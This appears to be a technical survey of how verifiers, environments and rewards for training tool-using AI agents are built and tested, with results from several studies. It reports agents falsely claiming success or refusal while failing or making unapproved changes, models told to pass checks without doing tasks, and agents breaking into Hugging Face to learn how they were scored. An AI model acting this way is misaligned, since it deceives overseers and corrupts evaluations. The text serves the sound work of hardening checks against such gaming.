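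In the main task, the user asks the agent to reopen an incident report and to move a planned system change to its next stage. The change needs approval from a review board, and the records show none. The agent should reopen the incident but decline to move the change. The goal check tests whether the incident is open again and whether the change still has its old status.

Khurdi kept three models out of the development work to test the findings on them. These models did damage in 20 runs of the main task, and the goal check scored 18 of those runs as successes. In those 18, the agent left the status unchanged but edited something else, such as the description of the change, its implementation plan or a note on the incident. Across all seven models for which Khurdi reports results on this task, the goal check scored a lower share of damaging runs as successes, 19 of 39. The released data contain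 58 damaging runs of the task. The goal check passed all 21 in which the status stayed the same and failed all 37 in which it changed.

That split is clean because the goal check reads only two fields. Khurdi's count of missed damage includes both unrequested notes on incidents and unapproved changes to a company's systems, which are much more serious. Grading the damage by severity is also difficult. In one run of another task, an agent reassigned 189 customer cases that it had no reason to touch, but the run received the lowest severity rating because the rating reflects only the worst single change.

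The same model could do damage in one run of a task and none in the next. On the three held-out models, damage occurred 42 times, across five combinations of model and task, and the highest rate for any combination was 12 of 16 runs. If damage occurs in a share $p$ of runs, the chance that $k$ runs all avoid it is $(1-p)^k$. Claude Opus 4.6 did damage in 5 of 32 runs of the main task, so a single test run would have missed the problem 84% of the time. An auditor would need about 18 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

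The general figures are less certain. For the models used in development, a single run missed the damage 80% of the time, averaged over 13 combinations of model and task. For the held-out models the average was 57.5%, but this covered only five combinations, and the plan Khurdi fixed before the runs required at least eight. Khurdi therefore reports the held-out figure as underpowered and does not treat it as confirmation. The held-out average falls to 49.4% if each damaging run, rather than each combination, is weighted equally.

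Five combinations are also too few to show that no task fails every time. Khurdi calculates that the result is consistent, at the 95% level, with up to 45% of damage-producing combinations failing every time. Khurdi also designed most of the tasks to cause damage at intermediate rates, so the figures do not estimate how often agents do damage in ordinary work. They are still a reason for developers to compare two checks on many rollouts of each task, because a few rollouts may contain none of the errors on which the checks disagree.

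### Tasks where nothing should change

Sometimes the right outcome is an unchanged database. Suppose the shop gives refunds only within 30 days, and a customer asks for one after two months. A good agent looks up the order and the policy, declines and explains why. An agent that sends an empty reply leaves the database in the same state, so a check that compares only final states gives both agents the same result.

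In the original τ-bench, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks. An agent running on GPT-4o resolved only 35% of the airline tasks.

Later versions fixed many other faults. Princeton HAL, a leaderboard for agents, lists known problems with the grading or wording of 24 of the 50 original airline tasks and offers a version without them. In March 2026, Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, released τ³-bench, which corrected wrong expected actions and ambiguous tasks. Cao compared the files and found that 29 of the 50 airline tasks had changed, but the text of the rules the agent must follow had not.

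Agents could still earn full marks by doing nothing. Zhang and colleagues tested each of the 50 airline tasks with an attempt that took no actions, and found 24 tasks whose reference solution changes nothing. The empty attempt earned full marks on 23 of those 24, close to half of all the airline tasks. The paper calls the benchmark τ²-bench, but it probably used the corrected airline tasks, because its audit also covers the banking tasks added in τ³-bench.

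Some of the corrections may have made the problem worse. In two tasks that Cao describes, the reference solution originally gave a delayed passenger a certificate, although the rules left it unclear whether the passenger qualified. The maintainers removed the certificate from the reference, so the agent now has nothing to change.

To credit a refusal, the verifier needs evidence that the agent did the work behind it. It can require a particular fact in the agent's message, such as the date the refund period ended. It can also require the relevant lookup, but that brings back a call check. τ²-bench also supports plain-language statements, such as "the agent explained why", but these need a judge, and none of the airline or banking tasks that Zhang and colleagues audited counts them toward the reward. AgentRelBench solves the problem more neatly by combining the request the agent should refuse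 with one it should carry out. An agent that does nothing on the main task fails, because the incident stays closed.

### The agent's report and the state

Agents often report success when they have failed, so reading an agent's closing message is simpler than checking the outcome but less reliable. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured this in AppWorld, where an agent finishes by writing "success" or "fail" to a status field. That status can be checked against the benchmark's own tests without interpreting the agent's prose.

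Advani started with 8,190 published runs by four model families, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, in four agent designs. Advani excluded two of the designs because they write "success" whenever they finish, regardless of how the task went. Advani also excluded 3,120 runs that ended without a status. That left 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status, and the agent had claimed success in 1,425 of them (76%).

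This share covers only selected failures by models that are now old, so it does not show how often agents in general make false claims. It would be lower if it included the failed runs that ended without a status, and higher if it included the two designs that always claim success.

More recent models also falsely claim success. Advani took 1,730 failed runs by eight model families on τ²-bench, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and sorted them by the wording of the agent's closing message. The agent claimed success in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, but only 3% of failed telecom runs. Telecom customers can check for themselves whether the phone works, which may be why false claims are rare there, though it is hard to be sure from only one such domain.

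A judge model that reads the conversation helps little, because it often marks a task as successful when the closing message is confident. Advani tried five judge models with several prompts, one of which included the full task specification. None scored above 0.65 at distinguishing false claims from real successes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Agents can also claim to have refused when they have not. On AgentRelBench's main task, Llama 3.3 declared a refusal but made the unapproved change anyway in 12 of 16 runs. A grader who read only the conversation would have recorded all 12 as safe refusals. Khurdi had expected other models to do the same, but the held-out models hardly ever did.

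Zhang and colleagues require verifiers to judge a requirement by the database state whenever that state can settle it, regardless of what was said in the conversation. They added this rule after seeing verifiers accept attempts in which the agent's words contradicted the database. Verifiers still need the conversation to check anything the database does not record, such as whether the agent asked the customer to confirm.

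### Harm by an unforeseen route

A check written in advance covers only the places its author thought of. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) tested this on a set of security tasks in which the agent receives harmful instructions, such as to steal a file. The original check looked for the stolen file in one place, so it reported no harm when the agent saved the same file under a different name.

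Setia and colleagues tried replacing the fixed check with a judge that inspects the environment after the agent finishes. The judge had read-only tools and a list of types of harm to look for, but it did not see the agent's actions or messages. For comparison, a second judge using the same model saw only the record of those actions and messages.

| Environment | Confirmed harms | Judge reading the state | Judge reading the record | At least one of the two |
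|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 44 | 89% | 68% | 93% |
| Web browser | 22 | 95% | 23% | 95% |
| Desktop tasks | 61 | 64% | 67% | 77% |

The table counts only harms on which both judges gave a verdict, and the state judge gave none on 26 of the 75 browser runs. Each judge found harms that the other missed. In most of the cases found only from the record, the harm was that the agent obeyed a malicious instruction, and the environment ended in the same state it started in. The state judge also missed a deletion because it had no copy of the earlier state and could not distinguish a deleted file from one that had never existed. Comparing the states before and after the run would have revealed the deletion.

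Giving one judge both sources worked worse than combining two separate verdicts. On the desktop tasks, the judge with both sources made 12.6 tool calls per run, about half the state judge's 24.1, and found 69% of the harms. A judge that already has an account of what happened apparently investigates less.

These judges are too expensive and too error-prone to replace ordinary checks in training. The state judge raised false alarms on 14 of 86 harmless desktop runs, compared with 6 for the judge that reads the record. The state judge cost about $0.51 per run with GPT-4.1, or $0.04 with a DeepSeek model. Setia and colleagues suggest running the state judge once over a set of tasks, then writing an ordinary check for each new route it finds.

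A whole-state comparison would have caught the renamed file without a judge, provided it covered the folder where the agent put it. But such a comparison misses any effects outside the state it covers. The shop's verifier compares only the shop's database, so if the agent also had an email tool and sent the customer's personal details to a stranger, the database could still match the target in every row.

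## Building tasks and testing their checks before training

A correct check can still produce a wrong reward if the environment around it is faulty. If `refund_order` crashed on every discounted order, an agent that acted correctly would still fail those tasks, and training would discourage its correct actions. Developers therefore have to test the environment, the task and the check together, preferably before training starts.

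### What a training environment needs

The reset before each attempt must restore the database and clear anything the verifier has stored. Otherwise, an attempt could earn credit for something an earlier one did. In *Trace2World*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 50 phone apps as browser environments from recordings of people using the real ones. Their reset restores the app's records and clears the event log, the transactions and the reward.

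Attempts that run at the same time must not affect one another. In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) launched 1,024 separate environments at each training step, 16 for each of 64 tasks. If two environments shared a database, a refund issued by one agent would show up in the other agent's final state.

The same call in the same state also has to return the same answer. Some developers save work by having a language model generate each tool's reply, but the model may report the same order as cancelled in one reply and pending in the next. A program with a database keeps consistent records and doesn't need a model call to generate each reply.

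Starting the tools separately for every rollout takes time and memory. *WEFT* (Mao, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces MegaMCP, a system that lets many rollouts share the same running tools while each keeps a private database. In a test with 100 tasks, the median wait for the first tool call was 4.8 seconds, compared with 10.5 seconds when each rollout installed its own tools. Running 50 sessions in one process cut memory use by 96%. MegaMCP also saves snapshots, so an agent can retry one part of a task without repeating the earlier steps.

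Finally, the agent must not be able to read or change the check. MegaMCP runs the verifier outside the agent's sandbox (its closed-off workspace) and gives the verifier the initial database, the final database and a complete record of tool calls. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR (August 2026) found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

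### A thousand generated environments

τ²-bench has only three environments, and an agent trained on so few may learn their quirks. When Wang, Xu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 10 environments, its scores fell sharply. With 100 they rose well above that level, and with 526 they rose further.

Agent World Model is a collection of 1,000 environments that GPT-5 generated in five stages.

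1. Scenarios. Starting from 100 popular website names, the model proposes apps. Filters keep those that create, change and delete records, such as shops and booking systems, and remove near-duplicates.

2. Tasks. For each app, the model writes ten requests that an agent could complete with tools, which makes 10,000 in all. The tasks come before any code because they determine what the app must be able to do.

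3. Database. The model defines the tables, then fills them with records that are meant to make every task possible.

4. Tools. The model first lists the tools and their arguments, then writes the program behind them. An average environment has 35 tools and nearly 2,000 lines of code.

5. Checks. For each task, the model writes code that compares the database before and after an attempt and extracts the relevant changes.

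The pipeline runs each piece of code as soon as the model writes it and returns any error to the model for correction, up to five times. It costs about $57 per 100 environments, including $2.21 for the checks.

Code that runs can still contain bugs. Two judge models inspected 100 of the environments; one found bugs in 74% of them and the other in 83%. They estimated that these bugs made 14.0% and 11.5% of tasks impossible, respectively. For EnvScaler, a similar system, the estimates were 57% and 47%.

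It is hard to tell an impossible task from a difficult one by rewards alone. The 8-billion-parameter model never solved 23.7% of its training tasks. Some of these may have been impossible, although Wang, Xu and colleagues take the result as evidence that the tasks are challenging.

### Combining code with a judge

The reward in Agent World Model joins three kinds of check. A badly formatted tool call ends the rollout immediately with a reward of −1. If the rollout ends normally, the checking code compares the two database states and passes its findings to a judge, GPT-5, which also reads the agent's actions. The judge chooses one of four labels, which determine the reward:

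$$R = \begin{cases} 1.0 & \text{completed} \\ 0.1 & \text{partially completed} \\ 0 & \text{agent error or environment error} \end{cases}$$

Rollouts in which a tool breaks are labeled "environment error" to distinguish them from rollouts in which the agent makes a mistake, but both earn a reward of 0. An agent that did everything right until `refund_order` crashed would therefore score lower than one whose refund went through. About 4% of training rollouts hit an environment error.

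Wang, Xu and colleagues added the judge because code alone can mark a correct attempt as failed when a tool times out or updates a record incompletely. They tested this by retraining the models with the code alone and with the judge alone. On τ²-bench, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 29.6% with the code, 26.4% with the judge and 33.5% with both. At 14 billion parameters, the judge alone beat the code alone, but using both was again best. Judging costs about $1.80 per training step, or less than a fifth of a cent per rollout.

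When GPT-5.1 judged 100 attempts five times each in a test, the reward flipped 9.2% of the time. The test measures only whether the judge agrees with itself, so the share of wrong verdicts could be higher.

The next table gives scores before and after training on 526 of the environments. The figure in brackets is the score after training on the same tasks with GPT-5 making up the tools' replies.

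| Model | BFCL v3 | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.9 → 64.5 (55.5) | 15.8 → 22.6 (13.7) | 6.2 → 6.7 (6.2) |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8 → 65.9 (52.5) | 26.4 → 33.5 (31.3) | 6.7 → 11.2 (6.2) |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.3 → 70.2 (67.7) | 36.7 → 39.0 (31.4) | 8.4 → 12.3 (10.6) |

Code environments outperformed simulated ones in every comparison. MCP-Universe, which uses real services, remained very hard for all three models. EnvScaler's models did better on τ²-bench, scoring 29.0% and 39.4% at the two smaller sizes.

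The BFCL gains are the largest but the hardest to interpret. Nearly all of the smaller models' improvement came on simple tasks. On multi-turn tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model lost 1.4 points and the 8-billion-parameter model gained 1.1. Wang, Xu and colleagues also changed the benchmark so that agents reached every tool through two general functions, one to list the tools and one to call them. With this setup, training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on one group of simple calls from 59.6% to 80.4%. Mao and colleagues, who follow each benchmark's own setup and use a later version of BFCL, report 90.2% for the model on that group both before and after the same training. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning to use the two functions.

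The training also made the 8-billion-parameter model worse at recognizing when it should not call a tool; its score fell from 76.4% to 70.8%. Wang, Xu and colleagues suspect that the format check caused this, because it penalizes refusals. The environments also contain no tasks that the agent should refuse.

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Davinci-Tool*, take more care to ensure that tasks are possible. In existing software, an agent first explores and reaches some result, and a model then writes a request for that result. A new attempt from the same starting state has to reach the result again. Yuan and colleagues also generate environments, in which they write a small program for each requirement of a task. They regenerate the task if a change it asks for is already in place at the start, which would remove a request to cancel an order that was already cancelled.

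This process produced 30,395 verified attempts. A 30-billion-parameter model learned to imitate them, then trained on pairs of better and worse actions from the same saved state. Its τ²-bench score rose from 52.4 to 85.1 after imitation and to 88.2 after training on the pairs. The starting model and training method differ from those of Agent World Model, so the scores don't show which way of building environments is better.

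### Attempts with a known verdict

Before a task enters training, a developer can test its check on attempts whose correct verdict is clear. Wang, Zhou and colleagues call these tests probes and require them for every version of an environment. Here are their probes applied to order 1042.

| Attempt | What happens | Expected verdict | What another verdict would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Rollout A | Pass | The task is impossible, or the check is wrong |
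| No action | The agent sends an empty reply | Fail, with no reward | The goal was met at the start, or an earlier attempt left changes behind |
| Wrong entity | The agent cancels and refunds order 1024 | Fail | The check accepts any cancelled order |
| Wrong value | Rollout D, with a refund to store credit | Fail | The check ignores the destination |
| Stopping early | The agent cancels the order and announces a refund it never sends | Fail, with partial credit at most | The check relies on the message, or only on the cancellation |
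| Repeated action | The agent calls `refund_order` twice | Depends on the final state | The check counts the same step twice |
| Alternative path | The agent reads the policy before opening the order | Pass | The check insists on one sequence of calls |
| Fresh reset | The developer runs rollout A, then resets | Order pending and paid, reward cleared | Records or rewards survive the reset |

An attempt that repeats the refund call passes if the shop's software rejects the second call, because the customer still has the right amount. It fails if the software pays her twice.

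A check is tested on the reference solution first because a check that rejected everything would still give the right verdict on every attempt that should fail. *Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that creates command-line tasks by altering existing ones. A model rewrites the instruction, files, solution, tests and software environment together, because if it changed only the instruction, the tests would still check the old task. A new task enters training only if its solution earns the full reward under its own tests. The paper compares four generation methods, each of which had to produce 194 to 210 task folders to get 100 accepted tasks.

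The other tests would have caught several of the faults already described. Testing with an empty reply would have exposed the 23 airline tasks that gave full marks for doing nothing. The wrong-value test would have shown that PROVE's reward scores rollout D almost as high as rollout A.

The table leaves out rollouts C and E. In rollout E the agent also changes the customer's address, and none of the probes completes the task while changing something else. A developer who wants a whole-state check should add a probe that does this. Rollout C can't be added until the shop decides whether the policy lookup is part of the task.

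### When the tests share the environment's mistakes

An environment can pass all these tests and still behave differently from the software it imitates, especially if one model wrote both the environment and the tests. In the Chinese shopping app Meituan, the first tap on "Disable quick pay" only opens a confirmation. One reconstruction of the app turned the setting off at the first tap. A check of the final setting missed this error, so an agent trained in the reconstruction would learn to stop one tap too soon.

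Wang, Zhou and colleagues guard against this by replaying the recorded tasks in the new environment. A separate checker, which has no access to the generated verifier, compares each replay with the original recording. To measure the effect of this check, they built a second set of environments that relied on self-written tests.

| Evidence used to accept the environment | Tasks reproduced faithfully | Gain in simulation | Gain on real phones |
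|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings of the real app | 91.1% | 16.7 points | 15.7 points |
| Tests written by the builder | 79.1% | 17.7 points | 9.7 points |

The agents trained with self-written tests appeared slightly better in simulation, but on real phones they kept little more than half of their gain. For the shop, the equivalent of the recordings would be a set of real cancellations and refunds handled by human staff.

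### Repairing faults during use

Some faults appear only after many agents have tried a task. It is then hard to tell what caused a failure, because the same failed verdict on order 1042 could have four causes.

| Cause | Example | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | It refunded the money to store credit | Nothing; the failure is a useful training signal |
| Environment | `refund_order` crashes on discounted orders | The tool's code |
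| Task | The order has already shipped, so nobody can cancel it | The request or the starting records |
| Verifier | The check compares the time of the last edit | The check |

Mao and colleagues automate this diagnosis in WEFT, whose 8,172 sets of tools and 11,884 long tasks are too many for people to inspect. A model reads the record of actions, the changes in state and the verdicts, and assigns each failure to a cause. It can compare runs of the same task under different agent software and with differently worded requests. A failure that appears in all of them suggests that the task or the environment is at fault. The model can also use scores from a judge that assesses the attempts separately. Where the judge disagrees with the executed check, the check may be wrong.

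A second model then revises only the faulty part. The system repeats the construction tests and collects new rollouts, which show whether the repair worked and may reveal other faults. If the agent alone was at fault, the system leaves the task unchanged.

After three rounds of repair, with the same tasks and number of rollouts, the share of tool calls that returned an error fell from 1.76% to 0.96%. A model trained on the resulting attempts gained 3.7 to 5.3 points on three benchmarks. The error rate counts failed calls in attempts that the system selected for training, so it doesn't measure how many wrong verdicts the repairs removed.

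If the first model misdiagnoses an agent's mistake as a verifier error, the repair could loosen a good check and create a false pass. Trace2World limits this risk by setting a description of how the app should behave before any repair begins. Repairs can change the code but not the description, and the system drops any task that still fails after three rounds.

Before reinforcement learning, Mao and colleagues filter the tasks again, keeping only those for which the judge's scores and the executed check's scores rise and fall together across trial attempts. Of 5,000 candidate tasks, 1,954 met this standard.

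### Searching for undeserved passes

Tests with a known verdict cover only the errors a developer has thought of. Developers can have another model look for other gaps before an agent finds them during training.

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (June 2026), Zhong, Segal and colleagues measured how common the gaps are. They told three leading models to pass the checks on 1,968 command-line tasks from five collections without doing the tasks. The models could not read the checks, but they got an undeserved pass on 323 tasks (16%). A judge model separated undeserved passes from honest ones, and Zhong and colleagues found no errors when they inspected the first 49 exploitable tasks. Because the models were told to cheat, the result shows how many checks an agent could beat, which may be more than it would beat in ordinary training.

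The same paper describes an automatic method of repair, in which three models take turns:

1. An attacker tries to pass the check without doing the task.
2. A fixer changes the check so that it rejects the attacker's attempt.
3. A solver does the task honestly. If the new check rejects the solver's work, the system discards the change.

The cycle of attack and repair runs up to ten times per task, because the attacker often finds another route after one is blocked. The attacker can read the check, which helps a weaker model find gaps that a stronger one might find without reading it. Tasks that use the same testing software share repairs.

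Zhong and colleagues used a small model, Gemini 3 Flash, to make the repairs and tested the results with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a task from KernelBench, in which agents write fast programs for graphics chips, the stronger model's rate of undeserved passes fell from 76% to 0%. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, it fell from 39% to 17%. Previously published methods for getting undeserved passes were harder to stop on Terminal-Bench, where their success rate fell only from 50% to 39%.

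The repairs also made the checks reject more honest work. On Terminal-Bench, the share of honest attempts that passed fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one case, the fixer added a comparison with a particular calculation, and the new check rejected valid solutions that set up the problem differently. Some of the other newly rejected attempts may have been honest but incorrect solutions that the old check had wrongly accepted.

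A check needs testing on more than the reference solution. To save time on KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues used the reference solution in place of the solver. The fixer then blocked the standard way of loading custom code. The reference solution did not use that method, so it kept passing, but the final check rejected every honest attempt in the evaluation. A further repair raised the share of honest attempts accepted to 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the rate of undeserved passes stayed at 0%.

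In October 2026, several of the same researchers published an improved version in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). The new version first moves scoring to a separate sandbox. When an attempt ends, the system copies over only the files the check needs, so the agent cannot tamper with the check directly. On Terminal-Bench, this alone cut Claude Opus 5's rate of undeserved passes from 69.9% to 30.1%.

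The attacker and fixer then work on what remains, and each repair must meet three conditions. A reviewer model must confirm that the repair hasn't removed a real requirement or changed the meaning of the task. The new check must accept a stored collection of honest solutions. A solver that has seen neither those solutions nor the check must be able to complete the task. The next table shows the results for Claude Opus 5, as shares of all attempts.

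| Task set | Honest attempts that pass | Undeserved passes, check hidden | Undeserved passes, check readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (102 tasks) | 93.1% → 91.2% | 69.9% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 63.1% |
| KernelBench (53 tasks) | 98.7% → 98.1% | 93.1% → 0.0% | 98.1% → 81.1% |
| SETA (155 tasks) | 95.3% → 90.3% | 90.1% → 35.1% | 98.9% → 74.2% |

The SETA tasks came from a set already known to be exploitable, which partly explains their high starting rates. The current version lowers the pass rate of honest attempts much less than the June version did, mainly because of the gates. Without them, the share of honest Terminal-Bench attempts that passed fell to 71.2%.

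The two papers report different numbers of originally exploitable tasks. Zeng and colleagues report 409 of 1,860, or 22%. Both papers report 3,632 undeserved passes by the same three models and 238 exploitable tasks in SETA, but for the Terminal-Bench family the June paper reports 85 exploitable tasks and the October paper reports 171.

The larger weakness is that an attacker who can read the repaired check still beats it most of the time. An agent in training normally cannot read the check, but it receives verdicts on thousands of attempts and can learn which shortcuts work. Zeng and colleagues tested the repaired checks only against models that were already trained, and they leave the effect of the repairs on training to later work.

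## Training on the agent's own attempts

Once a task has passed its tests, the agent can attempt it. The developer can then use the verifier's verdicts either to filter the attempts or to compute rewards. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) divides training on tool results in the same two ways. For order 1042, the verifier passes rollouts A, B and C and fails D, which sent the money to store credit.

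### Filtering and policy gradients

With filtering, the developer discards D and trains the model to predict the tokens the agent wrote in A, B and C. In the simplest version, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the developer trains on one large batch of passing rollouts from the starting model. Expert iteration repeats the cycle with smaller batches, each from the latest model, so later batches can contain solutions the starting model would rarely find.

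Filtering only needs the verifier to pass at least one rollout per task. It doesn't use the probability that the model gave each token, so the rollouts can come from an older version or from another model. It is also stable. Chen and colleagues found that expert iteration kept working on out-of-date rollouts, which often make reinforcement learning diverge. The drawback is that the agent learns very little from D. A refund to store credit becomes less likely only because other choices become more likely.

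Policy-gradient training uses D directly by lowering the probability of what the agent did in it. This requires several attempts at each task that earn different rewards, so the starting model has to succeed some of the time. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tried this training on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that almost never succeeded. Reinforcement learning alone raised its average score on three sets of coding and command-line tasks from 2.7% to 3.6%. After the model had learned to imitate a stronger model's attempts, reinforcement learning raised the average from 15.1% to 21.7%.

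Developers therefore tend to begin with imitation and switch to policy gradients when the agent passes often enough. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, gives a reason to go beyond imitation: a wrong early tool call may cause a failure only many turns later, and an agent that stops too soon can write fluently without finishing the task. Training on whole attempts and their results penalizes both errors. Filtering is still sensible when the rollouts are old, or when a developer cares more about stability than the last few points of performance.

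### From rewards to an update

Let $p_\theta(x)$ be the probability that the current model produces rollout $x$. Because $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, the gradient of the average reward is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\big].$$

The training program can therefore estimate the gradient from sampled rollouts and their rewards, without differentiating the shop's software or the verifier. The estimate takes four steps.

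1. Sample $K$ rollouts $x_1, \dots, x_K$ of the same task.

2. Subtract from each reward the average of the others:

$$A_k = R_k - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i \neq k} R_i$$

With raw rewards of 1 and 0, a failed rollout would have no effect on the update, but the subtraction gives it a negative weight. Because the other rollouts are independent of rollout $k$, the subtraction doesn't change the expected gradient. It also makes the estimate less noisy.

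3. Find the gradient of each rollout's log-probability, using only the agent's own tokens. A rollout also contains text from the tools, but that text depends on the database and not on $\theta$, so its terms drop out. If $a(x)$ is the set of positions where the model wrote the token,

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x) = \sum_{t \in a(x)} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

In practice, the program multiplies each token's term by 1 or 0. Without this mask, the agent would also learn to write order records like those `get_order` returns.

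4. Weight each rollout by its advantage, average over the group, and move the parameters a small step in the resulting direction:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A_k \sum_{t \in a(x_k)} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x_{k,t} \mid x_{k,<t})$$

This method is called REINFORCE leave-one-out. If $\bar{R}$ is the average of all $K$ rewards, its advantage can also be written as

$$A_k = \frac{K}{K-1}\,(R_k - \bar{R}).$$

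Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used alternative, divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

$$A_k^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_k - \bar{R}}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_K) + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. For order 1042, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Rollout | Reward | Average of the others | Leave-one-out advantage | GRPO advantage |
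|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 1 | 0.67 | +0.33 | +0.58 |
| B, opens the wrong order first | 1 | 0.67 | +0.33 | +0.58 |
| C, skips the policy lookup | 1 | 0.67 | +0.33 | +0.58 |
| D, refunds to store credit | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.73 |

Every action in a rollout gets the same advantage. In B, the wrong lookup gets +0.33, just like the refund. In D, the correct lookups get −1 along with the mistaken refund.

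If all four rollouts had passed, each reward would equal the average of the others, every advantage would be zero, and the group would teach the agent nothing. The same is true if all four fail. When attempts pass independently with probability $p$, the chance that all $K$ verdicts agree is

$$p^K + (1-p)^K.$$

With eight rollouts, the chance that all pass or all fail is below 1% for a task the agent passes half the time, 43% for one it passes nine times in ten, and 92% for one it passes once in a hundred.

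This is why developers select tasks by difficulty. For its search training, the Shanghai laboratory let the model attempt each question five times and kept about 2,000 questions that it answered correctly in some attempts and incorrectly in others. During instruction-following training, the laboratory dropped any group of attempts that all received the same reward.

In its tool-calling stage, *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* reused just 64 hard tasks, most of which the agent had nearly completed. A near miss gets the same zero reward as a hopeless attempt, so the paper adds a second score for failed rollouts, the share of checklist items they satisfied. The advantage from that score counts at half weight and lets the agent learn something even from a group in which every rollout failed.

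GRPO's division matters most when rewards are fractions, such as the share of unit tests passed. Suppose three rollouts pass all 20 tests and a fourth fails one, scoring 0.95. Leave-one-out gives the fourth an advantage of −0.05, while GRPO gives it −1.73, the same as if it had failed every test. The larger penalty would help if the failed test had caught something like rollout E's unrequested change of address. But if the test was too strict, GRPO would strongly discourage good work over a trivial difference.

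### LOOP: the methods compared on AppWorld

Chen and colleagues provide the clearest controlled comparison of these methods. Their own, called LOOP, uses leave-one-out advantages but makes several updates from each batch of rollouts. It corrects for the model's changes between updates with the ratio between each token's new and old probability:

$$r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})}$$

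It then maximizes

$$\frac{1}{|a(x)|}\sum_{t \in a(x)} \min\big(r_t A,\; A + \epsilon|A|\big).$$

Here $\epsilon$ limits how far a token's probability may move. An update stops raising a token's probability in a good rollout once it exceeds $1+\epsilon$ times the old value, and stops lowering it in a bad rollout once it falls below $1-\epsilon$ times the old value. This limit, known as clipping, comes from an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO).

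The starting model was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. It trained on 72 tasks, made up of three versions of each of 24 scenarios, all from the easier two of AppWorld's three difficulty levels. Adding tasks from the hardest level lowered performance. Each round sampled 40 tasks and ran six rollouts of each. The best run took 42 hours on 16 GPUs.

The table shows the share of tasks completed on two test sets. The harder set includes apps that the agent had not used in training.

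| Training method | Ordinary test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 21.0% |
| Imitating AppWorld's own solutions | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Filtering, one large batch | 47.9% | 26.4% |
| Repeated filtering | 58.3% | 32.8% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse actions, found by tree search | 57.0% | 31.8% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse rollouts | 59.0% | 36.3% |
| PPO with a second network that predicts rewards | 50.8% | 26.4% |
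| Leave-one-out, one update per batch | 57.2% | 36.7% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 58.0% | 39.5% |
| GRPO without a penalty for drifting from the starting model | 59.0% | 42.7% |
| LOOP with GRPO's division | 61.9% | 39.8% |
| LOOP | 71.3% | 45.7% |

For comparison, OpenAI's o1 scored 61.9% and 36.7% without any training on AppWorld.

Training the agent to imitate AppWorld's correct solutions made it far worse. Whoever wrote the solutions already knew what the databases contained. One solution, for example, sends a friend a list of films without first reading the message that asks for it. The agent memorized such steps and stopped looking things up.

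Filtering the model's own attempts avoided that problem. Chen and colleagues collected one large batch of 1,613 passing rollouts, which covered 87 of the 90 training tasks. A second large batch brought no significant gain, but the model scored 10 points higher when they repeated the filtering in small rounds.

On the ordinary test, the policy-gradient methods with one update per batch did no better than repeated filtering, so learning from failures was not enough to produce LOOP's lead. The lead appeared only when Chen and colleagues made several updates per batch and did not divide the advantages by the standard deviation. They suspect that dividing gives too much weight to tasks the agent nearly always solves or nearly always fails. The ratio also has to be computed separately for each token. With one ratio for a whole rollout, a change in a single token can stop the update for all the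 others, and the score fell to 53.3%.

The table overstates LOOP's margin because the 71.3% is from its best training run. LOOP averaged 66.4% on the ordinary test over three runs, about 6 points above GRPO without the drift penalty and less than 5 above o1. Chen and colleagues did not report repeated training runs for the filtering methods.

The agent's habits also changed on tasks kept out of training. After a failed call, the untrained agent gave up on that function 23% of the time, and the trained agent did so 8% of the time. The trained agent was about six times less likely to send several blocks of code at once without waiting for the first result, and it used the word "dummy", a sign of made-up passwords, six times less often. The thirtyfold fall in "assuming" and similar words was also measured on these tasks. On the training tasks, those words fell by only about a fifth, from 1.94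 to 1.54 per rollout, so the change in their use is less dependable than the other changes.

Chen and colleagues think variety in the agent's attempts kept it from memorizing the tasks, even though there were only 72. When the trained agent attempted one task 100 times, it succeeded 98 times, and 94 of those successes used a sequence of calls that no other success used.

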